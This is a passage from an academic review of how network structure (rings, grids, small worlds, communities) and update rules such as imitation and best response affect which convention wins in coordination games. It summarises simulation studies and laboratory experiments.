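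Details of the updating rule made almost no difference. P's share was 55.8% when everyone revised in every round and 55.9% when some players did not. It also differed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point between the two ways of breaking ties. But the chance that a player did not revise in a given round was never above 10%, so these runs do not include populations in which players revise one at a time.

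### Grids and small worlds

A two-dimensional grid lies between the ring and the random network. Neighbourhoods can overlap, as on a ring, but a cluster of the same size has a much longer edge. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, compared grids with random networks on which players had the same number of partners (4, 6 or 8). They began with half the population playing each strategy and tried several ways of copying.

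Under imitate-the-best, P did better in stag hunts on all these networks than in a well-mixed population. When each player had four partners, the grid and the random network gave similar results, and the boundaries between outcomes were in the same places. With six or eight partners, P did much better on the grid, where it took over almost completely in nearly all the stag hunts.

The grid with four partners has no clustering, because no two of a player's partners are partners with each other. The clustering coefficient is 0.40 with six partners and 0.43 with eight. Roca and colleagues conclude that a grid differs from a random network only when it has substantial clustering. This is the most direct evidence that overlapping neighbourhoods help P when the number of partners stays the same. But it comes from games in which the payoff from P is at least twice the payoff from R, so it does not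 cover the running example.

Clustering also helped P under proportional imitation. Under that rule, P had only a small advantage on random networks, and it shrank as the number of partners rose. On grids with six or eight partners, the advantage was large. Proportional imitation can therefore help P on some sparse networks, even though it fails to do so on sparse random ones.

Roca and colleagues replaced about 1% of the grid's links with random ones. This turns the grid into a "small world", in which most neighbourhoods still overlap but a few long links connect distant parts of the network. The population reached almost the same final outcomes, but sooner. In stag hunts, it also made little difference whether players revised one at a time or all together, which fills part of the gap left by the ring simulations.

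### When a cluster can spread on a grid

Ille (2011), in *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Local Interactions and Imitation*, the working paper behind the 2014 grid study, worked out when P can spread among imitators who each meet the eight players around them. Everyone copies the highest earner in view, all revise together, and nobody makes mistakes. For games in which r is at least t, the results in the notation used here are:

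| payoff of the R convention | what P can do |
|---|---|
| r < 5/8 | spread from a block of two by three players |
| 5/8 < r < 7/8 | win if large clusters of both kinds form early on |
| r > 7/8 | hold its own clusters, but not take over |

The running example falls in the middle row. An R-player surrounded by other R-players earns 5.6. A P-player on the straight edge of a large block has five P-playing partners and earns 5, so the R-players outside do not copy it. A small cluster of P-players can therefore survive in an R population without growing, as it can on a random network.

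Small islands of R, however, disappear. The P-player diagonally outside the corner of a rectangular island has only one R-playing partner and earns 7. The R-player at the corner sees this payoff and switches to P, so the island shrinks from its corners. P can therefore win from a mixed start even though it could not invade an R population from one small cluster. On a ring with the same eight partners per player, a single block of eight P-players would take over.

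Wider neighbourhoods eventually bring R back on the grid too. Ille shows this with a game based on the village of Palanpur in India, where farmers sow later than would give the best harvest. A farmer who sows early alone loses the seed to birds, but if many do so, each loses little. The game has r = 0.5 and t = 0.75, with early sowing as P. From random starts, the outcome depended on the size of the population:

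| players | partners with which P won | partners with which R first won |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 to 80 | 120 |
| 441 | 8 to 48 | 80 |

Having slightly more players begin with P raised the limit considerably. When 58% of players began with P, both populations needed 224 partners before they ended at R.

The rough estimate for random networks, which compares the best P-player and the best R-player in view at the start, gives a limit of a little over 20 partners for this game. The true limit may be lower, because that estimate overstated P's chances in dense networks. P's higher limit on the grid and the benefit of a larger population both fit the idea that clusters can spread there.

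Ille also varied how far players could see separately from how far they interacted. When 10,000 players saw only the eight around them, the population ended in a mixture, with about 95% playing P if they interacted with everyone within two steps and 0.5% if they interacted with everyone within three. When players saw everyone they interacted with, P won at both distances. As in the ring simulations, P does worse when people interact with many others but can observe only a few.

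### Communities and players with many partners

Real social networks contain communities, and some people have far more partners than others. Most studies that include these features use best response, so they do not directly test what happens among imitators.

Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, simulated best responders who revised one at a time, with either no mistakes or a 2% mistake rate. They used random networks, networks with a few very well-connected players, artificial social networks and a real co-authorship network of 1,024 researchers. Players averaged about six partners in each network.

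In stag hunts on the first two kinds of network, almost every run that started with an even split ended with everyone at one convention, and the type of network had little effect on which convention that was. On the social networks, both conventions could survive in separate communities if nobody made mistakes. Once most of a community had adopted one strategy, it had too few links to the outside to change it. With small mistake rates, the whole population usually settled on a single convention.

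Tomassini and Pestelacci conclude that clustering and communities promote efficient outcomes. When R is risk-dominant, the evidence is more mixed. Communities allowed P to survive in some games where R would otherwise have won, but they also protected R in games where P would have won. Some of the clearest benefits for P appeared in games where players earn nothing unless they match, and in those games P is also risk-dominant.

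The number of partners may affect best responders and imitators differently. Raducha and San Miguel report that Buskens and Snijders (2016) simulated best response on very small networks and found P more often when players had more partners on average and when the network was more centralised, meaning that its best-connected player had more partners. They add that other work did not confirm the importance of centralisation, and that *Evolutionary game theory* found centralisation could reduce cooperation in stag hunts under imitate-the-best. Results about centralisation under one rule therefore should not be applied to the other.

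*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) applies methods from statistical physics to best response and two rules for learning from experience, on much larger networks. In the simulations most relevant here, a player preferred P if at least 55% of their partners used it, which is almost the same tipping point as in the running example. Populations that started with few P-players quickly settled on R. P had a real chance of becoming the convention only when about half or more of the players started with it.

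Under best response, adding partners hardly changed which starting shares led to P, but it made populations less likely to get stuck in a mixture. Larger differences in how many partners players had allowed more mixed states with a high share of P-players and made outcomes less predictable. Dall'Asta also found that the players who kept a population from full coordination on P tended to have few partners.

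In one set of these simulations, Dall'Asta gradually turned a ring into a random network by replacing its links with random ones, keeping an average of four partners. The more links were replaced, the more often best responders reached P. On a ring, small blocks of R can spread among best responders, and random links make this harder. Among imitators in the running example, blocks of P spread instead on a ring with four partners, so random links should make it harder for P to spread from a small cluster.

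## What laboratory experiments show

P's success on rings and sparse random networks depends on people copying the highest earner they can see. Most laboratory experiments on coordination games have made this difficult, because after each round subjects usually learned what their neighbours had chosen but not what they had earned. Subjects also knew the payoff table, so they could work out a best response instead. These experiments are therefore better evidence on whether small neighbourhoods lead people to P than on whether imitation does.

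### Circles, lattices and closed groups

*Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) compared groups of three, in which everyone played with everyone else, with circles in which each person played with two neighbours. The groups quickly settled on P, while the circles eventually settled on R. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000) reported these results together with four new treatments.

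Two P-players earned 90 points each, and two R-players earned 80 each. In a mixed pair, the P-player earned 10 and the R-player 60. In normalised units, r is 0.875 and t is 0.625. P is the better reply only if more than 70% of a player's partners play it.

Students at the University of Karlsruhe played 20 rounds with the same neighbours. After each round, they learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each strategy. Those on a circle or lattice knew that their neighbours also played with other people, but not how the network was arranged or how many people it contained. The lattice was a four-by-four grid with its opposite edges joined.

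In some treatments, subjects earned the average of their payoffs from all their meetings. In others, they earned only the lowest of them, so a single R-playing neighbour cut a P-player's earnings to 10. Each treatment had eight separate populations:

| treatment | players | partners | P in round 1 | P over 20 rounds | populations that ever reached all-P | populations that ever reached all-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
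| closed group, lowest payoff | 3 | 2 | 71% | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| circle, lowest payoff | 8 | 2 | 53% | 25% | 1 | 8 |
| closed group, average payoff | 3 | 2 | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| circle, average payoff | 8 | 2 | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
| circle, average payoff | 16 | 4 | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| lattice, average payoff | 16 | 4 | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |

When the lowest payoff counted, subjects chose R significantly more often on circles than in closed groups. (According to the paper's introduction, all eight of these circles ended at R, but according to its results section, all eight reached all-R at some point and only four ended there.) With average payoffs, which are closer to the games in the imitation models, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

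The groups also differed in size as well as structure, with eight people in each circle and only three in each closed group. If each person independently starts with P with probability 0.7, the chance that everyone starts with P is about 34% in a group of three and 6% in a group of eight. Some of the closed groups' success may therefore come from their smaller size.

Increasing the number of neighbours on the circle from two to four made no lasting difference. This does not count against the ring theorem. Subjects could not see their neighbours' earnings, and even if they could have, four neighbours would have been too few. With r at 0.875, imitators need more than eight partners before P is certain to spread by itself. To meet the theorem's conditions, an experiment would need at least ten partners per person and more than 100 people on the circle.

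The difference between the circle and the lattice is harder to explain, because subjects in both treatments had four neighbours and read identical instructions. Berninghaus and colleagues found that subjects were more likely to choose R if they had seen their neighbours change choices often. Subjects on the lattice changed their own choice in 14.1% of decisions, compared with 10.9% on the circle.

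They simulated players on both networks to check whether the network itself could cause this. All the simulated players followed the same rule, choosing R with a probability that rose with the number of neighbours playing R. They changed their choice 50% of the time on the lattice and 27% on the circle, probably because a four-by-four lattice divides like a chessboard into two sets, with each player meeting only players from the other set. When everyone revises at once, the two sets can keep swapping strategies.

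Overlapping neighbourhoods therefore helped P among people, as they did in Roca and colleagues' simulations of imitators on grids. But the causes must differ, because the simulated imitators responded to visible earnings, while the human subjects responded to how unsettled their neighbours seemed.

### Choosing P against both rules

The closed groups allow a test of imitation, because their members could work out one another's earnings from the payoff table. Suppose two members play P and the third plays R. When earnings depend on the average payoff, the P-players earn 50 each and the R-player earns 60. An imitator would copy the R-player, and a best responder would also switch to R, which would have earned 70. Yet P-players in this position chose P again 83% of the time. When earnings depended on the lowest payoff, they chose P again 79% of the time, although they had earned 10 and the R-player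 60.

Berninghaus and colleagues consider looking ahead as a possible explanation. Giving up some points now may be worthwhile if it persuades the others to play P for the remaining rounds, but the potential gain shrinks as the end approaches. Consistent with this, on the average-payoff circle with two neighbours, subjects who had just seen one neighbour play P and one play R chose R 40% of the time in the first ten rounds and 60% in the last ten.

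The same change could occur if subjects began with optimistic beliefs and gradually revised them. In either case, the standard update rules omit the effect of earlier rounds, because they respond only to the latest one.

Subjects also tended to repeat their own choices. In the situation just described, those who had played R chose it again 82% of the time, while those who had played P switched to R only 20% of the time. This may be inertia, or some people may have been more inclined to play R from the beginning.

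### Circles and mixed groups of the same size

Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d'interactions et problème de coordination*, avoided the difference in population size by dividing 192 students in Strasbourg into 24 groups of eight. Each group played for 50 rounds, and each person had one partner per round. In half of the groups, that partner could be anyone in the group, while in the others it was one of two fixed neighbours on a circle. Subjects knew the payoff table, and those on a circle also knew the circle's layout.

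There were three versions of the game, with four mixed groups and four circles for each. In the table, a group counts as ending at a convention if at least seven of its members chose that strategy in the last round:

| r and t | share of P above which P is the better reply | mixed groups | circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 55% | 4 at P | 4 at P |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 67% | 3 at P, 1 at R | 2 at P, 2 at R |
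| 0.89 and 0.78 | 80% | 2 at P, 2 at R | 3 at R, 1 evenly split |

Circles ended at R slightly more often than mixed groups in the two riskier games, but with only four groups of each kind, the difference was not significant. The riskiness of the game had a clearer effect. Among the circles, P was significantly more common in the first version than in the third.

These results do not fit best response on a ring, which should favour R equally in all three games. Several circles began with seven P-players and one R-player, from which R should have spread, but all four circles in the first version of the game ended at P. Ellison's theory also predicts that circles settle faster than mixed groups, and they did not. *Global versus local interaction in coordination games*, a 1999 version of the study, describes the results as contrasting sharply with those of Keser and colleagues.

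Imitation does not explain the circles' success either. Subjects saw what their current partner had earned, but two people who choose the same strategy earn the same amount, and in a mixed pair the R-player earns more. Copying a higher-earning partner could only have turned P-players into R-players. Boun My and colleagues themselves argue that subjects had too little information about earnings in the group to imitate. (Antonioni and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, credit the 1999 version with finding that a kind of imitation fitted the circles better than best response. The published article does not report this.)

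Choices agreed with best response 86% of the time in mixed groups and 81% on circles. In the least risky game the figures were 84% and 74%, a statistically significant difference. The gap arises partly because someone who kept playing P after a neighbour played R counted as departing from best response. Boun My and colleagues suggest that such people were trying to persuade their neighbours, which may seem easier with two neighbours than with seven other group members.

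### Small worlds and cliques

Other experiments have used networks that look more like real social ones. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, compared rings, random networks and small worlds. Each network had 18 subjects, who had four neighbours on average and usually played 80 rounds. In most populations, a large majority chose P at the start and everyone chose it by the end. Subjects chose P significantly more often in small worlds than in the other two networks.

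Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, consider the differences small and doubt that they are statistically significant. Their own experiment used an equivalent game, with r = 0.5 and t = 0.75, in which P is the better reply if more than two thirds of one's partners play it. They placed 20 subjects at a time in one of two networks, in which everyone had five neighbours. One network was random, and the other consisted of four cliques of five people, in which each person played with the other four members and one outsider.

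Eighty subjects took part in groups of 20, and each group played 30 rounds on each of four networks. Subjects saw how many neighbours had chosen each strategy, but not what those neighbours had earned. About 85% chose P at the start, and the share then rose quickly towards 100%. The type of network did not significantly affect how often subjects chose P. Three quarters of the cliques ended with all five members playing P. In two of the eight clique networks, some cliques settled on P and others on R.

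Antonioni and colleagues chose the payoffs so that best responders would behave very differently on the two networks. When they simulated best response from the subjects' starting share of P, about 31% fewer players chose P on the random network than on the clique network. The difference disappeared when they simulated the rule the subjects had actually followed.

The probability that a subject chose P rose gradually as more neighbours played it, with only a small jump once more than two thirds did. Under best response, it would have jumped from zero to one at that point. Cassar had found that best response and inertia both helped to explain subjects' choices. The two findings are compatible if people tend to choose the best response but do not always do so.

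Frey, Corten and Buskens (2013), in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, used networks of only six people, who in most runs could see everyone's choices and positions. Subjects who had played before coordinated on P. Inexperienced groups reached a convention gradually, and their chance of reaching P did not depend on the network. Subjects' reactions when someone departed from an established convention cast doubt on the idea, central to the long-run theory of best response, that mistakes favour R.

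Buskens and Snijders (2016), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, review most of these experiments and find no consistent evidence that network structure matters. They point out that Frey and colleagues had little chance of detecting a difference, because experienced subjects reached P so quickly. The same problem affects any experiment in which nearly everyone starts with P.

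Cassar's rings show that we cannot identify the rule players follow just from seeing them settle on P. With r = 0.5, t = 0.75 and two neighbours on each side, four adjacent P-players would spread P among players who copied the best earner, while best responders would select R in the long run. The subjects mostly reached P, as imitators would. But they could not see their neighbours' earnings, and so many started with P that the result can be explained without imitation.

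### When people can see what others earn

Evidence of imitation also comes from a different kind of game. In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) had groups of three people act as competing firms for 60 rounds. Each person chose one of 40 numbered actions, which stood for amounts of a product to sell. The price fell as the group's total output rose, but subjects knew only that their earnings depended on all three choices and that the rule stayed the same. After each round, they saw everyone's choices and earnings.

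Producing was free in this game, so while the price was above zero, the firm that produced most earned most. Copying the highest earner therefore pushes output up until each firm produces 40 units, at which point the price is zero and nobody makes a profit. If each firm instead chose its best response to the others, each would produce 30. The 45 subjects produced about 34 units on average and chose 40 more often than any other amount. Their profits were around 40% below the best-response level.

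Apesteguia and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which groups reached the best-response outcome when subjects had just enough information to find it. When subjects could also see their rivals' choices and earnings, they competed harder. This is good evidence that visible earnings change behaviour in the direction expected from imitation.

A second treatment suggests that people do not simply copy whoever earned most. One person in each group received a bonus of 50 points every round, whatever they chose. Strict imitators would often copy this person even after a poor choice, and in simulations this raised profits by more than 35%. But the bonus did not significantly change the subjects' output or profits. They may have noticed that one person earned more even when everyone chose the same action, and allowed for it.

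This supports the idea that people learn from others' success, but it does not show that such learning leads to P. Everyone in these groups competed with everyone they observed, as in a complete network, where imitation gives P no advantage.

### Changing the number of partners

Like the comparison of circles with two and four neighbours, an experiment by Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, varied how many partners people had. Its 160 subjects played in networks of eight, where each person had two or three neighbours. Subjects who chose to coordinate gave up 100 or 130 points, depending on the treatment, and received 80 points for every neighbour who did the same, while those who chose not to coordinate earned nothing.

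When half of the people had three neighbours, more than 90% coordinated in every round. When only a quarter had three, the rate was roughly 50% to 70%. The cost made little difference to these overall rates.

More partners helped here because the cost was the same however many neighbours a person had. At either level it took two coordinating neighbours to cover it, so someone with two neighbours needed both to coordinate, while someone with three needed only two. In the imitation models, each meeting has its own payoff, so adding partners does not lower the share who must play P to make it the better reply. Subjects also knew the payoffs and received new neighbours every round, so the experiment could not test whether P spreads from a lasting cluster.

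None of these coordination experiments varied the number of partners among people who could see others' earnings but did not know the payoff table. The models make a clear prediction for that case. Take 18 people on a ring who play the game used by Cassar and by Antonioni and colleagues. Four adjacent people start with P, the other 14 start with R, and everyone revises in every round. If nobody makes a mistake, the two rules lead to these outcomes:

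| partners per person | copy the best earner in view | best response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the four stay at P and the rest at R | all R |
| 4 | all P after seven rounds | all R |
| 17 | all R | all R |

Only imitation predicts that P will spread when subjects have four partners but fail when they have 17. To test this, an experimenter would have to assign the first choices, because if 85% of the subjects started with P, as in the experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, imitators would reach P even with 17 partners.
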